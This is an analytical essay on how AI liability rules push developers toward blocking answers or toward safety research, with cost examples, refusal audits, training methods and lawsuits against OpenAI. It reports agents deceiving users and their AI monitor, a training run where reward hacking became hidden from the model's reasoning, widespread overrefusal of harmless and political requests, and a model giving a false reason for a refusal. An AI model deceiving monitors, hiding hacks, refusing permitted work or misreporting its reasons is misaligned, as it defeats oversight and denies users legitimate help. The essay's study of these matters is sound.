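Under strict liability, the developer blocks the question when refusals cost nothing. Research costing $0.7 million would make the question worth answering, but the developer would earn only $0.3 million from the answers. It therefore pays no damages and doesn't improve its model, and society loses $1.6 million a year compared with the best outcome.

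Under a negligence rule, if a court would consider answering reasonable, the developer answers, earns $0.5 million and funds no research. Society does almost as well as it could, but the victims bear $1 million a year in losses. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* treats this as a failing of the Hand formula, even when courts apply it perfectly.

The research costs $0.7 million and would prevent $0.8 million of harm, so a court that knew these figures could use the same formula to find the developer negligent for not doing it. But nobody knows the figures before the research is done. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to ask only whether a company used "well-established alignment techniques and safety practices". To go further, a plaintiff would have to prove that research nobody had carried out would have succeeded, which seems nearly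 impossible.

Suppose that each refusal irritates users enough to cost the developer $1 of other business. In the table, this business goes to a rival, so it is not counted as a loss to society. Answering loses the developer $0.5 million a year, while refusing loses it $1 million, so it answers. Because it will have to pay for all the harm, it gains by spending $0.7 million to avoid $0.8 million in damages. It still loses money on these questions but accepts the loss to keep its customers.

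Here h′ is the expected harm after research, and r is what a refusal costs the developer. If the developer would have answered anyway, research saves it h − h′ per question, or $0.80. If it would have blocked the question, research is worth only b + r − h′, or $0.30 when refusals are free, because blocking has already eliminated the damages and research can only make the question worth answering again. With these figures, research becomes worth funding once a refusal costs more than $0.40.

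Weil argued in his 2024 reply to van der Merwe and colleagues that if developers can make their systems much safer without giving up much of the benefit, liability mostly pushes them to do so. He also argued that only strict liability pushes them beyond established safety practices. Both claims hold in this example when refusals are expensive. When refusals are free, the developer ignores the opportunity to make the system safer, even though taking it would still be worthwhile for society.

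Assuming that research is certain to work overstates its value. Even when refusals are expensive, the developer should fund this programme only if its chance of success is above 87.5%, because below that the expected saving is smaller than the cost. Few research projects are that likely to succeed. But a discovery can keep preventing harm for years after spending on it stops, so the annual figures may understate its value.

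They also make blocking look cruder than it has to be. Suppose a filter could pick out the tenth of these questions that account for nine-tenths of the harm. A strictly liable developer would block those 100,000 questions and answer the other 900,000, which would now be profitable. Before the cost of the filter, society would gain $2.15 million a year, more than it gains from the research. A developer that can distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones should often just block the dangerous ones, but overrefusal becomes a serious problem when the developer cannot tell them apart.

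### Questions about medicine

Ramakrishnan's example is a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. A parent who has mistakenly given a child a second dose might ask such a question in the same words as someone planning an overdose.

Ramakrishnan thinks that a developer that had to pay whenever somebody used the answer to harm himself might rationally steer the model to "clam up" far more often than is desirable. The developer's interest would match society's if it had to pay only when giving the information was unjustified. He makes a similar point about a chatbot that helps doctors with diagnosis. A developer liable for every plausible but mistaken suggestion that leads to a death has a strong reason not to offer the chatbot, even if it saves many more patients than it harms.

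Mistaken verdicts and settlements will make developers somewhat too cautious under negligence as well, so that rule aligns private and social interests only imperfectly. Ramakrishnan acknowledges the problem but replies that judges can limit it by ruling that a developer owed no duty in a whole category of cases, or by dismissing a particular claim before it reaches a jury. Under strict liability, judges have fewer ways to protect a developer's reasonable decision to let a model answer.

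Fear of liability already influences how at least one developer thinks about its model. In its constitution for Claude, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Anthropic hopes that the model will offer frank help instead of "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". Anthropic wrote this when negligence was the only rule that clearly applied to it. The passage is therefore evidence that the temptation to block outputs exists, but not that strict liability causes it.

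The medicine example is more convincing about access to information than about research. Under a negligence rule, the model might well still answer the worried parent, but the developer has little reason to work out how the model could recognise the person planning an overdose.

One old reply is that a business that cannot pay for the damage it does should close. Ramakrishnan quotes an English judge who said in 1880 that if the reward from using a dangerous machine will not cover the damage, the machine is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". This would be right if the owner received all the benefit. In the invented example, the developer's 50 cents does not cover the $1 of harm, but users and others gain another $2, so suppressing the answer would leave the public worse off.

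Shavell's analysis of strict liability assumes that a business will pass its liability costs on in its prices. A blasting contractor adds the expected harm to the bill, and customers who value the excavation enough still pay. If a chatbot developer could likewise add a little over 50 cents to the price of this one answer, it would be willing to give it, and a user who expected to gain $2 would be willing to pay. But people who use a chatbot free of charge, or for a flat monthly fee, do not pay for each answer, so the developer cannot easily charge more for a risky one and refuses instead.

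Overrefusal should therefore be less of a problem in products that charge by use, such as a diagnostic tool sold to hospitals. Ramakrishnan suggests that liability may also distort developers' choice of markets. Because some people who use consumer chatbots have mental health problems, a developer may expect more lawsuits from consumers than from equally profitable business customers, and may favor the business market as a result. The people with the fewest alternatives would then lose access.

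### Paying for the external benefit

Defenders of strict liability, including Weil, want the government to pay for external benefits separately. Shavell gives the example of a blasting firm. Each job causes $5,000 of harm and brings $1,000 of benefit to third parties, perhaps because the firm hires people who would otherwise be unemployed. Ideally, the firm should pay the $4,000 difference and raise its price by that amount.

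Neither liability rule achieves this alone. Strict liability adds $5,000 to the price, which leads to slightly too little blasting, while negligence adds nothing and leads to far too much. If a strictly liable firm also receives a $1,000 subsidy for each job, its price rises by exactly $4,000. Shavell concludes that external benefits are a reason to combine strict liability with subsidies, not to prefer negligence.

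He adds in a footnote that, without the subsidy, the better rule depends on the amounts involved, and that larger external benefits favour negligence. Negligence is the better rule in the chatbot example. The ideal charge per answer is h − e = $1 − $2 = −$1, meaning the developer should receive $1. Negligence charges the developer nothing, which is $1 too much, but strict liability charges it $1, which is $2 too much.

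Weil accepts that AI has external benefits but considers relief from liability a badly targeted way to reward them. He thinks such relief makes sense only if liability reduces the external benefits by more than it reduces the external harm, and the government has no more precise way to reward the benefits. The first condition holds in the example, where blocking prevents $1 million of harm but eliminates $2 million of external benefit. The case for relief then depends on whether a sufficiently precise subsidy is possible.

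Ramakrishnan thinks it is not, and the table helps to show why. Suppose the strictly liable developer receives a general grant of $2 million a year, equal to the whole external benefit of answering. If refusals are free, it makes $2 million by refusing, $1.5 million by answering and $1.6 million by answering with research, so it still refuses. The grant might persuade the company to stay in business, but it doesn't change the choice for each answer because it adds the same amount to every row.

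With a payment of $2 per answer, by contrast, the developer makes nothing by refusing, $1.5 million by answering and $1.6 million by answering with research. Society's gains are the same in each case, so the developer funds the research and answers. Shavell's subsidy works this way because it rises with the number of jobs. His argument is therefore sound in principle, and Ramakrishnan's objection is about what a government could administer.

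This is a strong practical objection. An agency would have to estimate the value of an answer about paracetamol, a piece of security code and a suggested diagnosis for millions of different users. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature will create such a scheme soon or that anyone would have the expertise to run it. Paying per answer would also tempt developers to generate many worthless answers. The government could instead pay only after an injured victim had sued, but Ramakrishnan points out that this would amount to public compensation for AI accidents. There would then be little reason to make victims win a lawsuit first.

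A subsidy for research avoids most of these difficulties. Weil's suggestions include grants, tax credits and prizes, both for safety research and for beneficial uses of AI. In the example, the strictly liable developer with free refusals would gain $0.3 million from research that costs $0.7 million. A grant of slightly more than $0.4 million, paid only if the developer does the research, would make the research profitable. Once the research had reduced h to $0.20, the developer would answer the question without further payment. The government would have to judge research proposals, as it already does in other fields, but would not have to value individual answers.

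Under negligence, the same programme would need a grant of the full $0.7 million. Strict liability and research grants therefore work better together than separately. Even together, they would not lead the developer to give every useful answer. If research could reduce h only to 60 cents, the developer would still refuse the question, because an answer earns it only 50 cents.

### When research is worth more than blocking

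A developer that blocks too much may lose customers, and this is probably the strongest commercial reason to invest in research. The pressure is stronger when users pay well and can easily switch to a rival. A company loses little by refusing a rare question from someone who pays nothing. It also loses less when every other developer refuses the same question, because users have no better alternative, although one developer may then see a chance to win customers by answering.

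Weil observes that users can take their business elsewhere if an AI system harms them, whereas injured third parties have no such influence. A developer may lose a customer when its system refuses a request, but may not lose one when the system injures a stranger. Under a negligence rule, expensive refusals therefore encourage the developer to answer, but not to make the answers safer for strangers. The developer in the table funded research only when refusals were expensive and it was also liable for the harm.

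Some harm does not come from any single output that a filter could block. In one of Weil's examples, a user tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest method is to send phishing e-mails and steal people's identities, and it hides this well enough that even a careful user would not notice. In another of his examples, an agent running a clinical trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, and deceives the less capable AI system meant to monitor it. A filter that checks messages for forbidden topics would help little in either case, because writing to potential customers and recruiting patients are the tasks the agents were given.

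The developer could still use cruder blocks, such as forbidding the agent to send e-mail, requiring a person to approve every payment, or withdrawing the product. These measures reduce harm but also remove much of the reason for having an agent, so r is high. If customers are paying for unsupervised work, a model that can be trusted to do it is worth a great deal to the developer, and under strict liability the developer also benefits when the model commits fewer crimes. The case that strict liability encourages alignment research is therefore stronger for agents than for chatbots that answer questions.

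When a user could misuse code that most people would use innocently, as in one of Ramakrishnan's examples, developers cannot find a better answer through research. They can only get better at guessing who is asking. Strict liability for misuse that injures third parties is therefore likely to produce more refusals and identity checks, and not much alignment research. When a model malfunctions, by contrast, it could usually have given a better answer. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability carefully confined to clear malfunctions would largely avoid his objection about lost benefits, although he thinks negligence law could achieve the same result.

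Developers also have more reason to fund research when one discovery can fix many problems. A filter for questions about medicine doesn't improve answers to questions about delusions, but a method that stops a model from agreeing too readily with its user might improve both. In the example, research into one kind of question earns the strictly liable developer $0.3 million before research costs, even when refusals are free. If the same $0.7 million programme worked equally well for three kinds of question, it would earn $0.9 million, and the developer would fund it and answer all three. Developers of general-purpose models may therefore gain more from basic research than companies that make a single narrow product.

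Copying weakens the incentive to do safety research. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, explains that this research is a public good because one developer's use of an idea doesn't prevent others from using it, and it is hard to use an idea while keeping it secret. Markets generally provide too little of such goods, and Weil says that liability alone does not solve this problem.

If the million questions were divided equally among five developers, all strictly liable and all losing $1 for each refusal, the $0.7 million research programme would save them $0.8 million a year together but only $160,000 each. No developer would pay for the programme by itself, and each would prefer to wait for another to do so and then copy the result. A single developer handling all the questions would fund the research even if everyone copied it, because its own savings would cover the cost. Copying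 therefore matters less in a concentrated industry. But such an industry may also have fewer rivals to whom a frustrated user can turn, which reduces the developer's loss from each refusal.

Liability can at least reduce the number of people who have to cooperate to fund research. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out that, without liability, the countless potential victims of AI accidents would have to organise to pay for research that protects them all. Once developers bear the losses, only they need to cooperate. The paper proposes that the government top up their contributions through quadratic finance, which favours projects with more backers. In the scheme's usual form, a project that receives $100,000 from one developer gets no top-up, while a project that receives $100,000 from each of four developers ends up with a total of $1.6 million. The developers choose the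 projects, so officials do not have to decide which research is promising. Officials would have to guard against developers who fund each other's projects merely to collect the top-up, or who pose as several contributors.

### The October 2026 market model

Many AI products reach users through a chain of companies, in which a provider trains a general model and other firms build services on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market with one provider and at least two competing firms. Its example is travel agencies that use the provider's model to run their customer service chatbots. A chatbot might give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation.

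The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee for using the model, decides how much further safety training to do with its own data, and finally chooses how much to produce. Tsoy assumes that only the firms bear the cost of accidents, on the grounds that it is difficult to hold the provider responsible when it does not fully control what the firms do with its model. He reports that an extension in which the provider is liable gives similar results.

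In simplified notation, a firm's cost for each unit it produces is a + s/D^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, s measures how expensive accidents are, and D is the effective amount of safety data. The exponent β determines how quickly accidents decline as D grows. The formula follows the pattern researchers have found in training language models, where each addition of data reduces errors by less than the last. If the provider collects n data points and the firm collects k, then D = k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The provider's data adds less to D than the firm's because it is less relevant to the firm's business.

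Each firm has a target level of D that depends on its accident costs and the price of data, and it buys whatever the provider has not supplied. If the target is 100 and the provider's data is worth 60 to the firm, the firm adds 40. If it is worth 120, the firm adds nothing. Extra spending by the provider can therefore reduce what the firms spend, but it never reduces the total.

The provider invests even though it pays for no accidents, because firms will pay higher fees for a safer model. One round of training benefits every firm, so the return grows with the number of firms, and in a large enough market the provider may do all the safety training itself. This supports the idea that shared fixes favour research. Holding the firms liable can also influence the provider through the fees it can charge.

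The provider may still invest too little, since it captures only part of the benefit. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and has data with ρ = ½. As long as the firms are also paying for some training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The finished products are no less safe then, because the firms make up the difference, but each firm pays separately for improvements that the provider could have bought once for everybody. The firms would collectively be willing to pay the provider to do more, but they can't arrange this because each negotiates with it separately. The firms tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants an advantage over its competitors.

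Tsoy also compares several kinds of government action. Higher fines for accidents increase total safety spending but reduce profits, which may slow the adoption of AI. Minimum safety standards for either the provider or the firms never lower total safety spending, though very strict ones may drive the provider out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari had found in an earlier model that weak safety rules could backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to their model, which treats safety costs more simply and leaves out competition between firms. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, at public expense, and a subsidy to the provider may help with the bargaining problem. If the firms do some of the training themselves, however, total safety spending rises only when the government subsidises their data rather than the provider's.

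These results give reason to hope that making companies pay for accidents will lead to better models, but they depend on an assumption that removes the choice between blocking and research. In Tsoy's model, more safety spending never makes the AI less useful. He assumes that companies have already chosen the best balance between safety and usefulness and that additional data only helps them reach it. The improvements he considers include teaching an AI to refuse to give unqualified advice. A travel agency's chatbot would count as safer whether it learned to decline all questions about cancellation rights or to answer them correctly, and Tsoy's model has no term for what customers lose when it declines. The model's measure of welfare also leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, although an appendix considers a version that includes it.

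The main analysis has only one provider, so no rival can copy its research, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic accidents. Tsoy's model is therefore most useful for ordinary errors in products built on a shared AI model, where it gives good reasons to expect the provider to do some safety work even if it is not liable itself. It cannot predict how much of that work will consist of training the AI model to refuse requests.

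## Whether models that refuse more are safer

When a developer blocks risky questions, the model is supposed to do less harm but give fewer useful answers. Researchers can test this by sending a model thousands of requests and counting how often it refuses harmless ones and helps with harmful ones. Some models rarely make either mistake, and at least one refuses many harmless requests but still helps with harmful ones. Refusing more can make a particular model safer, but sometimes the model then refuses an unreasonable number of harmless requests. Some kinds of training reduce both mistakes.

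### Counting refusals

Tests of overrefusal use harmless requests that look risky. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives the example of a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, replied that it could not help anyone harm "any living being, including a Python process", apparently reacting to the word "kill" rather than to what the user wanted.

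Large tests produce more answers than people can read, so researchers usually have another language model judge them. The judge labels each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The overrefusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the tested model refuses. The harmful compliance rate is the share of a separate set of harmful requests that it answers unsafely. Researchers need both rates because a model that refused every request would have a harmful compliance rate of zero but be useless.

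These tests treat every request as either harmless or harmful, so they leave out requests where an answer carries some risk but is still worth giving, such as a parent's question about a double dose of medicine. They also tend to overlook vague answers. If the parent gets three paragraphs of general advice about storing medicines safely, the judge will probably mark the answer as safe.

Most refusal tests consist of single questions, whereas some of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern conversations that went on for weeks. When a man tells a chatbot that his mother is plotting to kill him, the chatbot's mistake is to agree with him, not to grant a request it should have refused. A model could do well on both measures and still make that mistake, so refusal tests are more informative about misuse than about malfunctions.

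### The May 2026 audit

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models whose weights anyone can download, including several generations of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They used four sets of prompts. OR-Bench has 80,359 harmless requests that look risky and 655 harmful ones. XSTest is much smaller and pairs safe questions with similarly worded unsafe ones. ToxiGen has about 250,000 prompts about 13 demographic groups, half of them toxic, and BOLD has 7,201 harmless prompts based on Wikipedia. The models produced more than 7.1 million answers. Two judge models, one each from the Llama and Qwen families, labelled the answers.

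On OR-Bench, overrefusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% according to the paper's main text, although its full results put three models even lower. These are some of the OR-Bench results:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
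| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.38% | 1.76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability to harmful requests. Across the 21 models, the correlation between overrefusal (refusing harmless requests) and harmful compliance was −0.032, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 would mean that harmful compliance fell in a straight line as overrefusal rose. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. The larger Qwen model made almost no mistakes of either kind.

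That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends heavily on Airavata. Among the other 20 models, the published OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.40, meaning that models that refused more tended to give fewer unsafe answers. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in twelve. Even if the relationship is real, differences in overrefusal account for only about 16% of the variation in harmful compliance. A refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to safety, though it probably has some value.

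Harmful compliance is also hard to measure. The two judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.990 for overrefusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.11% of the toxic prompts unsafely according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that gave partial help or came with a disclaimer, and a jury might well find those answers hard to assess too.

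Models from the same family had similar rates from one generation to the next, so Al Hasan and Biswas attribute most of the differences to fine-tuning, not to size or architecture. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reaches a compatible conclusion about Google's Gemini models. It describes supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, as a high-leverage place to intervene. If this is right, developers can strongly influence both rates.

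The audited models date from 2023 to early 2025, and none is a frontier model today, so their percentages don't show how often current chatbots refuse. But they show that a model can have a low rate of complying with harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. A court should therefore be wary of treating a high refusal rate as evidence of reasonable care.

### Different models and different choices

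The audit cannot show how a developer would respond to liability, because it did not test a change in the law. Its models also differ in size, training data, and their developers' skill and legal exposure. Because of these differences, the correlation could be near zero even if every developer faced a strict trade-off.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a skilled developer can build a model that refuses 1% of harmless requests and answers 4% of harmful ones, or one that refuses 4% and answers 1%. A less skilled developer can build one that refuses 10% and answers 13%, or one that refuses 13% and answers 10%. Each developer can prevent harm by choosing the model that refuses more. But whichever models they choose, the less skilled developer's model refuses more and does more harm. Anyone who compared only the finished models would wrongly conclude that refusing more doesn't reduce harm,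 or even increases it.

The audit doesn't show a clear link between developers' legal exposure and the caution of their models. Meta, which has a lot to lose in American courts, made the cautious Llama-3-8B, and the permissive DeepSeek model is Chinese, but Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, is nearly as cautious as Llama-3-8B. Meta also made Llama-3.3-70B, which refused only 0.26% of the harmless requests on OR-Bench and answered 4.36% of the harmful ones unsafely. Following one developer as its legal exposure changed would be a better test, and the refusals that companies have introduced during litigation come closer to that.

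*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compares two generations of models from each of four companies. Each model received 726 prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and people rated the responses. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused substantially less often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and gave harmful answers more often. Alibaba's newer model refused somewhat more than its predecessor and was slightly safer. Mistral was the exception to this pattern, since its newer model refused a little less but was also slightly safer.

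The results for three of the four companies therefore fit the idea that refusing more makes a model safer. This partly follows from the study's design, because every prompt invited a harmful response and raters could always score a refusal as harmless. The study did not test how often the older models refused harmless requests. A new generation of models also differs from the last in much more than how often it refuses.

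### Training that reduces both mistakes

A cleaner comparison trains the same model in several ways. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* with six open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When they tested three of the models with this reasoning switched off, the models were much better at refusing harmful requests. Their method, PreSafe, therefore trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it reasons.

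Chen and colleagues first record which requests a safe model refuses. The safe model can be the reasoning model itself with its reasoning switched off. They train a small classifier to predict those refusals, then adjust the reasoning model's weights so that its internal state contains the same prediction before it writes anything. At the same time, they train the reasoning model in the ordinary way on refusals and good answers. They discard the classifier at the end, so users get a single model with different weights and no added filter.

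With PreSafe, refusals of harmful requests rose from 33–74%, depending on the model, to 93–97%. Refusals of harmless requests fell in two models and rose in four. The largest fall was in Qwen3-4B, from 16.8% to 10.4%, and the largest rise was in a DeepSeek model, from 4.0% to 11.4%. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, not ones chosen because they looked risky, so a refusal rate above 10% would anger paying customers. Deciding first may also have a drawback that this test could not detect, because a model that refuses before it reasons cannot use its reasoning to work out that an odd request is innocent.

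Chen and colleagues also applied a rival method, R2D, to the same models. Qwen3-8B refused 95.5% of harmful requests and 10.8% of harmless ones with PreSafe, compared with 98.5% and 71.8% with R2D. The R2D version is safer in the narrow sense that it lets through 1.5% of harmful requests instead of 4.5%, but it also refuses 61 more of every hundred harmless requests.

PreSafe teaches a model to refuse, but it counts as alignment research because it improves the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When Chen and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model on refusals and good answers alone, without the classifier's signal, 53.6% of a set of disguised harmful requests got through, compared with 18.8% with the signal. The R2D version of Qwen3-8B also has different weights, but it refuses most ordinary instructions, so its effects are close to those of output suppression.

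Developers can also intervene during pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained versions of a small model with 1.7 billion weights. They rewrote harmful passages to explain why the behaviour was dangerous and turned the worst into examples of someone declining a request. In some versions they also added a marker to harmful text. The models were trained on this material from the start, or only after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and another version was trained only on safe text.

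Before any fine-tuning, the version trained only on safe text was the least safe in ordinary use. Introducing the safety material after 20% or 60% of training usually produced the safest model, while introducing it at the beginning or after 20% slightly reduced overrefusal. The safety material did not reduce general ability. The version trained on it from the start averaged 37.2% on seven standard tests, compared with 36.1% for the version trained only on safe text.

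This is alignment research because it changes what the model learns about dangerous subjects. The result is also evidence against the crudest form of blocking, keeping those subjects out of the training data altogether. But much larger models may behave differently. The judge in this study also counted unhelpful answers to harmless requests as compliance, so the model may have been less helpful than it appeared.

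The marker can also be used to filter text as the model writes it. Software follows ten possible continuations and drops the half that are most likely, by the model's own predictions, to lead to the marker. This filter made models safer when the marked text had been present from the start of pretraining, but those models also refused modestly more harmless requests. Without the filter, the same training had slightly reduced overrefusal.

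OpenAI introduced another approach, "safe completions", with GPT-5 in 2025. It had previously trained its models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. The new training grades the answer itself, penalising unsafe content according to its severity and otherwise rewarding helpfulness. A model trained this way could tell the worried parent the maximum safe dose and how to reach a poison helpline without giving details that would help someone plan an overdose.

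In the earlier invented example, a full answer was worth $0.50 to the developer and $2 to others but caused $1 of expected harm, so under strict liability the developer refused. Suppose a safe completion keeps four-fifths of both benefits and removes nine-tenths of the harm. The developer now gains $0.40 and pays $0.10 in expected damages, so it answers. Society's net gain is $1.90, more than the $1.50 from a full answer.

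OpenAI reported that training on safe completions made its models both safer and more helpful than training based on refusals, with the clearest safety gains on questions that have both innocent and dangerous uses. This seems to conflict with the test by Ford and colleagues, in which GPT-5 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o. The two findings may be compatible, because OpenAI's main comparison was with a different model, o3, and a partial answer contains material a rater can object to, while a refusal does not. Safe completions count as alignment research because the model itself learns to write a better answer. A developer facing strict liability would still want to know how often a partial answer leads to a lawsuit that a refusal would have avoided.

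A developer can also pass risky topics to a less capable model. Suppose the weaker model's answer is worth half as much to everyone and causes a fifth of the harm. The developer gains $0.25 and pays $0.20, so it slightly prefers this to refusing. Society gains $1.05, which is more than it gets from a refusal but less than the $1.50 from the stronger model's full answer. The developer needs no research beyond a way to recognise the topic. This is a mild form of output suppression, because the stronger model itself does not change.

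Whether a weaker model causes less harm depends on the topic. It is worse at programming, so it gives less help to someone who wants to attack a power station. But it may also give a worse schedule to a patient who asks how to taper off her medication. Passing requests to a weaker model is therefore a sensible precaution against misuse, but a doubtful one against mistakes.

### Penalising the visible signs

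Training can also remove the visible signs of a problem and leave the problem in place. For example, Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google discovered a penalty for reward hacking had mistakenly been applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task, such as by altering the test that checks a piece of code.

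Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. As training went on, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. But the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%.

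Suppose the number of hacks grew in line with those signs. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to about 80. A developer that tracked the model's vocabulary would have thought the problem had more than halved, when it had grown by about a quarter.

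In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. One small run cannot show how common the effect is. Google treats this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The result is also a warning about liability, although it did not involve a lawsuit. Damages depend on what a plaintiff can see and prove, and developers may find it easiest to train away the sentences that would look bad in court. Google's finding does not imply that ordinary safety training, which penalises a model's final answers rather than its reasoning, is futile. An answer that affirms a delusion is itself harmful, so removing it helps. But if the answer is a symptom of a broader problem, such as a habit of pleasing the user, that problem may remain even when the model gives fewer bad answers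 in testing.

### What refusing costs political speech

Overrefusal rates measure how often a model refuses requests, but not what people lose as a result. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) comes closer to measuring that loss by testing requests of obvious public value. In March 2026, the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, gave seven kinds of request to 10 models from six developers. It asked for protest flyers, satirical limericks, opinions about governments, and material that justified or joked about violence.

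Half the requests concerned Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The others concerned Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Board sent every request from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply, and switched off the cloud providers' optional filters. It collected 13,524 answers and counted some evasions as refusals, such as a limerick that contained no criticism. Many tests miss this kind of failure.

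On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. There was no such gap for other requests. For both groups, models declined to give opinions 41% of the time and refused more than 90% of requests involving violence. Refusal rates also differed widely between developers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the critical requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones, whereas xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of either.

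Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump every time the Board asked for one, but always refused to write one against Xi Jinping. When it declined to criticise Turkey's president, it cited a rule that applied to any political figure "regardless of country", but the Trump flyers show that it followed no such rule. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable, so a user who believes it may be misinformed as well as denied help.

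These refusals deny people material that is lawful where they live, and much of its value goes to people other than the developer. The 20-percentage-point gap is a fair estimate of how much more often the models refused because of the country, but it does not fully measure the harm the refusals cause or might prevent. Some models cited the danger to protesters, which is real for someone in Riyadh, but the Board did not try to measure any harm avoided.

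The gap also isn't evidence that liability causes overrefusal. The Board could not determine the cause, and suggests that training data, alignment methods and deliberate restrictions may all contribute. An American developer, for example, has little reason to fear a tort suit over a limerick about the King of Thailand. Developers have released newer models since March, and these may behave differently.

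An Australian activist who gets a refusal from one chatbot can try another, and in March Grok 4 Fast would have written the flyer. But many people use these models through other companies' products, and they may not know which model refused or that a different one would have agreed. The developer then loses little business by refusing, and that is when a strictly liable company has the least reason to pay for research into a better answer.

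## What AI companies changed after being sued

OpenAI is the defendant in most of the recent injury suits over chatbots, and it has published dated accounts of many of its changes, so readers can compare ChatGPT before and after the lawsuits began. Since the Raine family sued in August 2025, OpenAI has retrained ChatGPT to respond better to people in crisis. ChatGPT has also stopped imitating Agatha Christie, so users have lost some answers they could get before. Both changes may have reduced what OpenAI expects to pay in court.

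### Suits over deaths, delusions and violence

Character Technologies faced these claims first. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024, and other families followed. In early November 2025, *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025), a running count on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, listed five product liability suits against Character.AI and Google and one against OpenAI. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with families in several states, including Garcia, on undisclosed terms.

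Matthew and Maria Raine filed the one suit against OpenAI on 26 August 2025, over the death of their son Adam. *Artificial Intelligence*, a case file from the legal news service MLex, lists claims in both strict liability and negligence, for defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI therefore has to prepare for a court to apply either rule.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) described them as the possible start of a mass tort, a large group of similar injury claims. According to the plaintiffs' breakdown of these seven and the Raine case, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight suits concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, two of them minors.

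In February 2026 the Superior Court of California coordinated these eight suits with four later ones. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over a son's killing of his mother. Coordination keeps the courts from having to decide the same questions twelve times, but it makes the oldest case wait for the others.

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits, which they expect to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026) says he had no history of mental illness, and alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If that account is right, a filter that looks for talk of self-harm might have missed much of what went wrong.

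Other suits concern violence. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims filed 30 suits against OpenAI on 2 September, according to a Guardian report posted on the website of their lawyers, Edelson (2026). The province also sued that month.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026, and its complaint also seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, Stan reported. The eight state attorneys general who sued on 14 October rely mainly on consumer protection law. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, Bernard and Hendrix explain. Such a case may depend more on OpenAI's public statements than on what ChatGPT wrote to one user.

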